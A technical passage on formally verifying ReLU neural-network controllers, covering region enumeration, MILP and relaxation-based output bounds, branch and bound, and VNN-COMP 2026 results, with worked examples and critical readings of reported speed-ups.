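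The remaining inequalities correspond to the region's facets, its flat outer faces, and there are usually few of them. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that the regions of a ReLU network with n inputs have at most 2n facets on average, however many units the network has. (The proof excludes a negligible set of specially aligned weights, but these do matter in control.) In a network with 300 units and five inputs, at most ten of the 300 inequalities per region are needed on average, and the rest are redundant.

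Solving one linear program for each inequality would be slow, so Vincent and Schwager first enclose the region in a box and drop the inequalities that the whole box satisfies. This removed as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities in their tests.

Exact copies of an inequality need separate treatment. A small network from Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, shows how easily they arise. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computes max(-x₂, min(0, -x₁)):

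- Units 1, 2 and 3 receive x₁, x₂ and -x₂, and output h₁, h₂ and h₃.
- Units 4, 5 and 6 receive -h₁ + h₂ - h₃, h₂ and h₃.
- The network outputs unit 4 minus unit 5 plus unit 6.

At the state (2, 1), units 1, 2 and 5 are on. The output formula is -x₂, and the six inequalities are x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, -x₂ ≤ 0, x₂ - x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Three of them are the same condition, x₂ ≥ 0. If a program tests each copy against all the other inequalities, every copy looks redundant, and deleting all three would make the region too large. Vincent and Schwager therefore remove duplicates before they run any linear program. The resulting region is 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁, a wedge with two facets.

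### Walking across the facets

Trying all 2ᴺ activation patterns would mean about 10¹⁵ of them for 50 units. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, RPM, only ever looks at patterns next to ones it has already found:

1. Run the network at a starting state in the interior of some region, and record the activation pattern.
2. From the pattern, compute the formula and the inequalities. Remove the redundant inequalities and store the region.
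3. For each facet that remains, work out the activation pattern on the other side.
4. Add every new pattern to a queue.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

On Controller A, a walk that starts at x = 0.5 finds the region [-1.25, 1.25] and its two facets. Crossing x = 1.25 switches the first unit off and leads to the region where u = -1. Crossing x = -1.25 switches the second unit on and leads to the region where u = 1. The outer regions have no other neighbours inside [-2, 2], so the walk ends after three regions without checking the impossible fourth pattern. In general, the walk reaches every region because the regions fill the input space and a chain of shared facets connects any two of them.

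In step 3, flipping only the unit whose inequality defines the facet can fail when units depend on each other. Suppose the walk is in the wedge 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ of the six-unit network and has to cross the facet x₂ = 0. Flipping only unit 2 gives a pattern with units 2 and 3 both off, which requires x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 at once. This leaves only a line, which has no area, so the walk gets stuck. On the far side of the facet, units 2 and 5 are off and units 3 and 6 are on, so all four units have to change together.

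Vincent and Schwager prove a rule for setting each unit's state on the other side of a facet. A unit keeps its state unless its inequality coincides with the facet, as for units 2, 3 and 5, or is trivial, as for unit 6, whose inequality in the wedge is 0 ≤ 0. The program goes through these exceptions layer by layer and sets each unit so that its new inequality is either the facet's inequality reversed or trivial.

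The walk produces usable results from the start. Vincent and Schwager tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They checked whether the networks ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that do, RPM found a region containing such a case in 0.01 seconds. The fastest exact method in their comparison, which processes the network layer by layer and gives no answer until it finishes, took more than five seconds on each. For two networks that never do, RPM could not stop early and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the other method.

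### Hyperlyve's parallel enumeration

RPM compares each new pattern with a single list of all patterns found so far, which is awkward to share among many processors. Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids a shared list by following the network's layers.

The first hidden layer cuts the query set along straight boundaries, one for each unit. Inside each resulting piece, every second-layer unit receives an affine function of the state, so the second layer also makes straight cuts there. These cuts bend only where they pass from one first-layer piece to another. Each second-layer piece therefore lies inside exactly one first-layer piece, its parent, and each parent can be subdivided independently. Hyperlyve assigns each parent to a free processor.

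Within a parent, the program crosses facets much as RPM does. It flips all the units whose boundaries coincide with the facet, and skips the resulting pattern if it has already visited it in this parent. Otherwise it solves a small linear program for the largest ball that fits inside the new region. If the radius is at or below a small cutoff, the program discards the region as having no interior. If the radius is larger, Qhull, a standard geometry program, computes all the region's facets and corners together. Yarbrough and colleagues expect this to be faster than testing each inequality with a linear program when there are few inputs, and slower when there are many. Regions of the last hidden layer go straight to Hyperlyve's stability tests, so the tests can begin before the enumeration ends.

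The abstract of their paper gives a speed-up of more than 150 times over competing tools. The comparison covers RPM and Relucent, a tool by Gaines and Bi, on eight networks, with a limit of one hour per run. Times are in seconds:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 77.6 |
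| Lorenz Lyapunov | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | Wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov | 6 | 24 | 284 | Wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 940.2 |

The 150-fold figure matches one entry, the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. The speed-up over RPM on the same network is about 44-fold. On three of the networks, each with fewer than a thousand regions, one of the older tools was faster. Hyperlyve never took less than 4.6 seconds, which looks like a fixed start-up time. The test machine had 64 processor cores, which most benefit a method built to run in parallel. I would give more weight to the TaxiNet and Rejoin rows, where only Hyperlyve finished, than to the 150-fold figure.

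### When many boundaries meet at the origin

Many enumeration methods assume general position, meaning that boundaries do not line up by coincidence. Under this assumption, with n inputs, at most n boundaries pass through any one point, and crossing a facet switches exactly one unit. The assumption seems harmless because randomly chosen weights satisfy it with probability 1. Gaines and Bi also assume general position.

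To prove that a system settles, control engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else and decreases along every trajectory. If a ReLU network computes that function, the target must be a corner of some region, because a piecewise-affine function can have an isolated minimum only at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues put the target at the origin and set every constant in the first layer to zero, so that all the first-layer boundaries pass through it. This deliberately violates general position. In their Lorenz network, 24 planes meet at the origin of a three-dimensional space, where general position would allow at most three.

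In general position, n boundaries meet at a corner and divide the space around it into 2ⁿ regions, one for each combination of sides. In the plane, two lines meet at a corner and form four regions. If three lines pass through one point, they form six regions, and two of the eight on/off combinations of the three units never occur. A program that assumes two lines meet at every corner will list only four regions there and miss the other two.

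RPM returned wrong results on both Lyapunov networks in the comparison, which Yarbrough and colleagues attribute to the many boundaries meeting at the origin. But RPM's crossing rule allows several units to switch at once, so the fault probably lies elsewhere, plausibly in the redundancy test. For example, suppose the region x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 also has the redundant inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The boundary of that inequality touches the region only at the origin, so the linear program's maximum exactly equals the limit. A rounding error in the last digit can then make the inequality look like a facet, and the walk crosses into a region that doesn't exist. Hyperlyve is partly protected against this because it checks that each new region has room for a ball. Relucent also completed both networks, so breaking the assumption does not always cause a failure.

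### How many regions to expect

For one hidden layer there is an exact bound. Suppose N lines already divide the plane and we add another. The new line crosses each of the others at most once, so they cut it into at most N + 1 segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. The new line therefore adds at most N + 1 regions. The same argument works in higher dimensions, and adding up the contributions gives at most

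C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, n)

regions for N units and n inputs, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. For 50 units this is 1,276 regions with two inputs and 18,260,636 with six. Both are tiny next to the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable patterns, but a list of 1,276 regions takes moments to process and one of 18 million is a serious computation.

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) use this to bound the running time of verification. They fix the number of inputs, the query set and the polytope of allowed outputs, and let the number of units in a single hidden layer grow. Their algorithm lists the regions and solves one linear program per region for each output constraint, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. This is consistent with the NP-completeness of verification, because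 that proof uses one network input for each variable in a logic puzzle, so hard puzzles need many inputs.

The degree of this polynomial bound rises with the number of inputs, however. For N units and n inputs, the bound contains N to the power n + 2, excluding the time needed to solve each linear program. With six inputs, that is an eighth power. The number of regions grows roughly as Nⁿ/n!, so doubling the units produces about four times as many regions with two inputs and 64 times as many with six.

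Ferlez and Shoukry prove the result for single-layer networks and for one deep design, the two-level lattice network, which takes minimums of affine functions and then the maximum of those minimums. Rewriting an ordinary deep network in that form may take exponentially more units, so the theorem does not establish the same result for deep controllers in general.

Depth can multiply the number of regions, because each layer divides the pieces left by the one before. In a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, each layer can divide a piece into at most 529 parts, so there are at most 529³ regions, or about 148 million. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka quote a lower bound which implies that some choice of weights for this network produces at least 34.7 million regions.

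Trained networks have far fewer regions than this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks of this shape to classify random points with random labels, and counted every region in the square from -1 to 1. The networks had about 1,151 regions before training. With 500 training points, the average rose as high as 4,341. With 10,000 points, which the networks failed to learn, it fell to 41. All these counts are below 4,657, the most that the same 96 units could produce in a single layer. With three inputs, the networks began with about 12,657 regions and had between 6,163 and 12,209 after 100 passes through the data, depending on the number of points.

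These were classifiers trained on random labels, so the exact numbers won't carry over to controllers. Still, the collapse to 41 regions suggests that a controller with very few regions may be easy to verify only because its training failed.

In RPM's own examples, a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units had 166 regions, and a learned model of an oscillator with two layers of 20 had 248. Feeding the oscillator model's output back into it to predict ten steps ahead gives a single deeper network, which had 33,946 regions. The largest example chained a camera model, a controller and a model of a taxiing aircraft. It had only two state variables but 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours.

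The number of regions also depends on the size of the query set. A unit that stays on or off over the whole set doesn't divide it, because the unit's boundary lies outside the set. This may be why the LunarLander network, with eight inputs and 128 units, had only 734 regions in the Hyperlyve comparison.

Knowing the number of regions in advance would help, but Stargalla and colleagues prove that no efficient method can compute it exactly, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, no efficient method can even estimate it roughly in general, under similar assumptions. In practice, one can start the walk with a time limit and see how quickly the queue grows. If it keeps growing, methods that bound the output without listing regions are the better choice.

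Published counts are also not always comparable. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a region in use. Depending on the definition, their six-unit network has seven, five, four or three regions. It has seven activation patterns, but two occur only on lines, which have no area, so a facet walk would list five regions. Those five use only three different formulas.

### Missing regions, duplicates and boundary states

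A list of regions supports a proof only if it covers the whole query set, and thin regions are the most likely to be missing. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka find regions by evaluating the network at many sampled states and collecting the formulas that appear. This is easy to program, but, like testing by simulation, it can miss whatever lies between the samples. Qi and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero and LeCun that uniform sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding small regions as the input dimension grows.

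The modified version of Controller A, with its narrow spike between 1.005 and 1.009, has six regions in [-2, 2]. The 401 evenly spaced states fall in four of them and miss the two that form the spike, where the control laws are u = 999.2x - 1005 and u = -1000.8x + 1009. A facet walk finds both, however thin they are, because they lie next to regions that it visits.

A walk can still lose thin regions if it has a size cutoff like Hyperlyve's. Each side of the spike is 0.002 wide, so the largest ball inside it has radius 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.001, a walk coming from the left would discard the first side of the spike. It does not continue through discarded regions, so it would also lose everything beyond 1.005. With more inputs, the walk can usually get around a discarded region, so it loses only the thin region itself. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their walk finds every region, but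 the proof does not account for the cutoff.

The best way to detect a missing region is to check that every facet in the interior of the query set has a stored region on both sides. The sampled list for the spike fails this check because one region ends at 1.005 and the next begins at 1.009. Adding up the volumes is a weaker check. The sampled regions have a total length of 3.996 instead of 4, and in a larger problem a shortfall that small could be mistaken for rounding error.

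Duplicated regions make the total volume too large. They can arise when a unit's input is zero throughout a region, as with unit 6 in the wedge 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁. Calling that unit on or off changes only the pattern, not the region or the formula, so a program that identifies regions by their patterns may store the wedge twice. RPM counts an input of exactly zero as off, which prevents this duplication in exact arithmetic, but a rounding error can turn the zero into a tiny positive number. Duplicates do not make a proof wrong, but they waste time and make the volume check unreliable, because their extra volume can offset that of a missing region. Two neighbouring regions with the same formula are not duplicates, and an engineer can merge them if their union is convex.

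States on a boundary cause problems mainly at the start of a walk. The origin is a natural starting point because it is often the target state, but in the six-unit network every unit's input is zero there. All six units therefore count as off, which gives the formula u = 0 and a "region" that is a half-line with no area. The formula is correct at the origin but wrong just below it, where u = -x₂. A unit input of zero, or within rounding error of zero, indicates this problem. Moving the starting state by a small random amount usually fixes it.

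Once the list is complete, the output at a boundary state is unambiguous because the neighbouring formulas agree there, but their slopes can differ. At x = 1.25, Controller A's slopes are -0.8 and 0, so an analysis that depends on the slope has to consider both regions.

A last check compares the stored formulas with the original network at a few thousand random states, where the outputs should agree to within rounding error. This quickly catches mistakes in the matrices, but it can miss a thin region for the same reason the 401 simulations did.

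## Bounding the controller's output over a polytope

Actuators have limits, so engineers often start by asking how large the control input u can get over the query set. For Controller A on [-2, 2], the table of its three regions shows that the maximum is 1. Larger controllers need a systematic method. An engineer can solve one linear program per region, give the whole network to a mixed-integer solver, split ReLUs into on and off cases only where necessary, or replace each ReLU with a simpler approximation and refine the result. The same methods find the smallest input, which is minus the largest value of -u.

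Most of these methods first need rough bounds on what each unit receives, and interval arithmetic supplies them. Controller A's units receive s₁ = 1 - 0.8x and s₂ = -1 - 0.8x. For x in [-2, 2], s₁ lies in [-0.6, 2.6] and s₂ in [-2.6, 0.6]. The units' outputs h₁ and h₂ therefore lie in [0, 2.6] and [0, 0.6], and u = -1 + h₁ - h₂ lies between

-1 + 0 - 0.6 = -1.6 and -1 + 2.6 - 0 = 1.6.

This bound is sound but loose, because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs only at x = -2, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only for x ≥ -1.25. Such bounds can be extremely loose when large weights cancel. For the modified Controller A with the narrow spike, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1987.6, while the true maximum is about 1.19.

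Interval bounds can also show that a unit is stable, meaning that its input keeps the same sign over the whole query set. A stable unit is affine on that set. Both of Controller A's units are unstable on [-2, 2].

### One linear program per region

Once the regions are known, an LP finds the largest output on the part of each region inside the query set, and the largest of these maxima is the exact answer. For Controller A, the three maxima are 1 on [-2, -1.25], 1 on [-1.25, 1.25] (at the left end) and -1 on [1.25, 2]. With the spike added, the LP for the thin region between 1.005 and 1.007 returns 1.19, which the 401 simulations missed.

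Each LP has one variable per plant state, however many units the network has, so the amount of computation depends almost entirely on the number of regions. This method is the best choice when the list of regions already exists or is short. If the engineer later changes the actuator limit or shrinks the query set, the list can be reused and only the small LPs need solving again.

### A mixed-integer program for the whole network

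A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) avoids listing regions by giving each unit a variable d that must be 0 or 1. Let s be the unit's input, h its output, and L and U valid bounds on s, with L < 0 < U. (The capitals keep the upper bound apart from the control input u.) The four constraints are

h ≥ 0

h ≥ s

h ≤ U·d

h ≤ s - L(1 - d).

If d = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. The fourth becomes s ≥ L, which holds anyway. If d = 1, the second and fourth force h = s, the first requires s ≥ 0, and the third only repeats that s ≤ U. Either way h = ReLU(s). For Controller A, the complete program is

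maximise -1 + h₁ - h₂

subject to -2 ≤ x ≤ 2, s₁ = 1 - 0.8x, s₂ = -1 - 0.8x

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ s₁, h₁ ≤ 2.6d₁, h₁ ≤ s₁ + 0.6(1 - d₁)

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ s₂, h₂ ≤ 0.6d₂, h₂ ≤ s₂ + 2.6(1 - d₂)

with d₁ and d₂ equal to 0 or 1.

Its maximum is 1, the exact answer.

The encoding is exact for any ReLU network, meaning that eliminating the internal variables leaves exactly the pairs (x, u) on the network's graph over the query set. In any solution of the constraints, each first-layer unit has h = ReLU(s), so its output is what the network would compute from x. The same then holds for each later layer up to u, so every remaining pair is a true input-output pair. Conversely, for any state in the query set, the values the network computes satisfy all the constraints when d = 1 for the units that are on and d = 0 for the others, so no true pair is missing. Gokavarapu proves the equivalence for a single unit and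 applies it to each unit in turn.

The second half of this argument fails if L or U is wrong. Suppose someone enters 1.5 instead of 2.6 as the upper bound for Controller A's first unit. The constraints then require s₁ ≤ 1.5, which excludes every state below -0.625, and the solver reports a largest input of 0.5 without indicating an error.

Some formulations use one large constant M for every unit instead of separate bounds. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, do this to check a controller against its input limits, with one MILP for each limit. They require M to exceed the largest output of any unit. M must also be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative input to any unit, or the program will exclude states where a unit's input is far below zero.

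A very large M is safe but slows the solver down. MILP solvers begin by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary LP whose maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. They then fix some of the variables at 0 or 1 and solve again. Controller A's first LP gives 1.1125 with the bounds above and 5 with M = 10 for both units, so the solver has more to rule out with the larger M. Tighter bounds can also shrink the program by showing that more units are stable, since stable units need no binary variable.

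A MILP is a good choice for a small controller when the engineer wants the exact maximum and a state that attains it, particularly if a commercial solver is available. It is also easy to check by eye. Each additional unstable unit doubles the number of cases the solver may have to consider.

### Splitting cases only when needed

A verifier can also avoid most of the on/off choices. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that a logic solver that treats each ReLU as an "either on or off" condition may end up trying every combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly.

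The simplex method keeps a value for every variable and repeatedly repairs values that violate their bounds. Reluplex also allows a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, and repairs these inconsistencies as it goes. Suppose we want to know whether Controller A's output can reach 0.5, and we start from the values at x = 0, which are s₁ = h₁ = 1, s₂ = -1, h₂ = 0 and u = 0. Raising u to 0.5 requires h₁ = 1.5, which makes the first unit inconsistent because its input is still 1. Raising s₁ to 1.5 repairs it and moves x to -0.625, where s₂ = -0.5 and h₂ = 0. All the values are now consistent, so the output can reach 0.5, and the procedure found this without splitting into cases where a unit is on or off. Katz and colleagues work through a similar two-unit network, also without a split.

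Repairs can cycle without progress, especially when no solution exists. In the experiments, Reluplex split a unit into its two cases only after five repairs to that unit. Each split tightens the bounds on other variables, which may make further units stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others. Reluplex also identifies which split caused a contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

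*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) classifies the procedure as a special case of branch and bound, in which the repairs are a search for a counterexample. Finding one ends the run, but failing to find one does not prove safety, so a proof still depends on the splits and the bounds.

Reluplex returns only yes or no, so finding a maximum takes several runs. For Controller A, the output at x = 0 shows that the maximum is at least 0, and the interval bound shows that it is at most 1.6. Each run can halve this range, so eight runs locate the maximum to within 0.01.

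The main test used the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Together they replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. On eight simple questions, each with a "yes" answer, Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones that required no case splitting.

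The harder safety properties took far longer to prove. One concerns the networks' score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four.

Few engineers would choose the original program today, but lazy splitting suits questions with many "and" and "or" conditions because a logic solver handles these directly. NeuralSAT, a current tool from George Mason University, combines this kind of logical search with the faster bounds described next.

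### Relaxing each unit

A relaxation gives up exactness for speed. On a graph of h against s, the ReLU curve between L and U is two line segments with a corner at zero. The smallest convex set containing them is the triangle with corners (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U), described by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, and h ≤ U(s - L)/(U - L).

The MILP constraints allow exactly this triangle when d can take any value from 0 to 1. The third constraint gives d ≥ h/U. Since L is negative, the fourth then gives h ≤ s - L + L·d ≤ s - L + L·h/U, which rearranges to the sloping upper edge. Gokavarapu proves the converse, that every point of the triangle satisfies the constraints for some d from 0 to 1.

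For Controller A the upper edges are

h₁ ≤ (2.6/3.2)(s₁ + 0.6) = 1.3 - 0.65x

h₂ ≤ (0.6/3.2)(s₂ + 2.6) = 0.3 - 0.15x.

To make u = -1 + h₁ - h₂ as large as possible, take h₁ on its upper edge and h₂ as small as allowed, which is max(0, -1 - 0.8x). For x ≥ -1.25 this gives u = 0.3 - 0.65x, which grows as x falls. For x ≤ -1.25 it gives u = 1.3 + 0.15x, which shrinks as x falls. The maximum is at x = -1.25:

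u = 0.3 + 0.8125 = 1.1125.

The same calculation for the minimum gives -1.1125 at x = 1.25. The excess over the exact answer comes from the first unit. Its true output at x = -1.25 is 2, but the triangle allows 2.1125.

| Method | Bounds on Controller A's output over [-2, 2] |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | -1.6 to 1.6 |
| Triangle relaxation | -1.1125 to 1.1125 |
| Exact (regions or MILP) | -1 to 1 |

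In a deeper network, the triangle relaxation of each ReLU needs bounds on that unit's input, which depends on earlier units. In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) compute these bounds layer by layer, solving two LPs per unit with the triangles already built as constraints. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from interval arithmetic, but the LPs gain variables with every layer.

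#### Linear bounds without an LP solver

Most leading tools use a relaxation that takes less computation and bounds each unstable unit between two straight lines. The upper line is the triangle's upper edge, and the lower line is h = α·s, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers gives a single affine bound on the output. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

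For Controller A's upper bound, the first unit needs its upper line and the second its lower line:

u ≤ -1 + (1.3 - 0.65x) - α(-1 - 0.8x) = 0.3 + α + (0.8α - 0.65)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of the right-hand side on [-2, 2] is 1.6, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.8125, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.1125, the same as the triangle relaxation gives. The choice of slope can therefore matter as much as the choice of relaxation. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose α refers to these slopes, chooses them by gradient ascent, the same kind of iterative adjustment used to train networks.

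A relaxation alone is the right choice when the limit is far from the true output. If Controller A's actuator accepts inputs up to 1.2, the triangle relaxation proves that the controller respects the limit. If the actuator accepts inputs only up to 1.05, the relaxation is inconclusive, even though the controller's output never exceeds 1.

### Refining by branch and bound

Dividing the problem into cases and relaxing each one again can tighten the bound. Controller A's second unit gives two cases. If it is on, then x ≤ -1.25, the first unit is also on, and u is exactly 1. If it is off, then x ≥ -1.25 and h₂ = 0. The first unit's upper bound falls from 2.6 to 2, so its upper edge now passes through the true value at x = -1.25, and the relaxation gives u ≤ 1. The exact maximum is therefore found with one split, but only if the first unit's bound is recomputed, because the old value of 2.6 would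 still give 1.1125 in the second case.

The method keeps a list of unsettled cases. It discards a case once the bound proves the property there, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits the case again. If it splits on units, it eventually finishes because there are finitely many on/off patterns.

Cutting the set of states also works. Dividing [-2, 2] at zero leaves one unstable unit in each half, and the relaxation again gives a maximum of 1. Rubies-Royo and colleagues note that the relaxation becomes exact once a box of states lies inside one region. They choose where to cut using shadow prices, which measure how fast an LP's optimum changes as a constraint moves. LP solvers compute these anyway, so the verifier can estimate with little extra computation which cut will tighten the relaxed units most.

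Cutting the set of states makes sense for a controller with a few state variables and many units. With hundreds of inputs, one cut barely reduces the set, and splitting units usually tightens the bounds more.

α,β-CROWN runs branch and bound on a GPU, which processes many cases at once. β weights the conditions that splits introduce. In the case where s₂ ≤ 0, -s₂ cannot be negative, so adding β times -s₂ to an upper bound leaves it valid for any β ≥ 0. The program adjusts β together with α to make the bound as low as possible, and so needs no LP solver. According to the developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the tool also derives extra inequalities that cut away false behaviours, and for smaller networks it can pass its tight unit bounds to a MILP solver.

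A tool of this kind is a sensible first choice for most controllers with hundreds of units. Checking whether the output ever exceeds a given limit is easier with it than finding the maximum, but the engineer usually has a limit to check.

### Query sets that are not boxes

Safety questions about controllers often concern sets with slanted sides, such as a region of a Lyapunov function or the set where the controller switches from one mode to another. Methods that use LPs need little change to handle a polytope of this kind, because its inequalities become extra constraints in the LP or MILP, as in Karg and Lucia's formulation. For a union of polytopes, the engineer solves the problem on each and takes the largest answer.

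The usual tools compute linear bounds over a box. Enclosing the query set in a box is sound but can make the bounds much looser. For example, the maximum of x₁ + x₂ on the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 is 1, but on the smallest enclosing box it is 2, at the corner (1, 1), which lies outside the diamond. Branch and bound would need many small boxes to exclude the corners. Replacing a union with its convex hull can also loosen the bounds, since the hull includes the gaps between the pieces.

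*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a simple repair in which the existing tool computes its affine upper bound over the enclosing box, and LPs then maximise that bound over the actual query set, with one LP for each polytope in the union. The affine bound is no tighter than before. Only the maximisation changes, so the number of LPs doesn't depend on the number of units in the network.

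The docking example concerns a spacecraft with two position and two velocity coordinates. The allowed positions form an octagon with a small square around the dock removed, and the allowed velocities form another octagon. Four polytopes cover the resulting set. Verifying the speed limit requires showing that a function is negative over the whole set for each of eight directions. In the diagonal directions, the box gives an upper bound of +23.1, at a corner outside the octagon, which is too loose to prove this. The LPs give -0.82, which proves it without any splitting. The controller is a conventional linear one, so the example tests how the method handles the shape of the query set but not how it handles neural controllers.

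The other two systems, a robot arm and an epidemic model, do have neural controllers, with tanh units. Their Lyapunov functions are ReLU networks, and the verification treats each region of those networks as a separate query set. Clip-and-Verify, the component of α,β-CROWN that handles linear constraints on the input approximately, is the baseline. Times are in seconds, on one processor core except in the GPU column:

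| System | Baseline on GPU, undivided | Baseline, by region | Baseline with exact last step, by region | Fit-LRP with simple branching, by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 7.5 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Robot arm | 27,205 | 9,701 | 8,806 | 8,253 |
| Epidemic | 25,665 | 6,078 | 5,791 | 4,178 |

The abstract reports 47 times less branching on the hardest region, a 15-fold cut in worst-case time and a 6.1-fold speed-up over the GPU. All three match the results for the epidemic system, where the gains were largest. Most of the advantage over the GPU comes from dividing the problem into regions, which the baseline can do too. The cleanest test of the idea, changing only the last step of the baseline, reduced total time by 23% on docking, 9% on the robot arm and 5% on the epidemic.

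The effect is much larger on a few difficult regions than on average. For one region of the robot arm, the exact last step reduced the number of branches from 36,372 to 1,890 and the time from about 100 seconds to 10.4. If an engineer has enough processors to handle all regions in parallel, the time for the slowest region matters more than the total because it determines how long the engineer waits.

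### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The annual verification competition is the broadest test of what current tools can handle. Researchers propose benchmarks in spring, and teams submit their tools in July. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 3,618 instances.

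α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. They recorded one for α,β-CROWN, in a count that also includes missing counterexamples.

The table gives the number of instances each of the top four tools solved, on the benchmarks closest to control and on those with smooth activations:

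| Benchmark | Nonlinear operations | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Two-level lattice | ReLU | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| LSNC-ReLU | ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| cersyve | ReLU | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Distribution shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| NN4Sys | ReLU, sigmoid | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
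| ML4ACOPF | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| YOLO | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| Vision transformer | Softmax and others | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

Verification tools have improved greatly on the ACAS Xu benchmark since 2017. α,β-CROWN solved most instances in less than three seconds each, well within the time limit of 116 seconds. One of the properties tested was that a particular network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex had failed to settle this, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The newer tools also use GPUs, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

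The lattice networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. For each instance, a tool must decide whether the single output stays on one side of a given number over the square [-2, 2]². Five tools solved all 32 instances, including SobolBox, which samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and declares the property true if it finds no violation. Its developers acknowledge that this is unsound, so a correct answer in the competition isn't necessarily a proof. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network, with special rules for rounding errors, but they don't yet require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

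The two control benchmarks test properties of a closed loop, with the controller, the plant model and a certificate combined into one network. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a drone moving in a vertical plane, over random ring-shaped sets defined by a Lyapunov function. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 instances and found counterexamples to the other 12, but no other tool proved any. The plant model is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's dynamics, so the proofs hold for that model and not necessarily for the real drone.

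In cersyve, the tools check whether a trained safety certificate is valid over the whole bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Six of the 12 certificates were valid. Three simpler tools found counterexamples to all six invalid certificates but did not prove any of the others valid, as tools that search for failures often cannot rule them out.

Smooth activations evidently don't prevent verification, because six tools solved every distribution-shift instance, on networks with at least 342,000 parameters. Relaxations can enclose a sigmoid curve between straight lines much as they enclose a ReLU. The vision transformers were much harder, even though the benchmark's designers had made them unusually small. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result may be unreliable. ACT gave ten incorrect results on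 other benchmarks, and a false proof on this one would probably go unnoticed because the designers had removed instances with easily found counterexamples.

### What hard instances have in common

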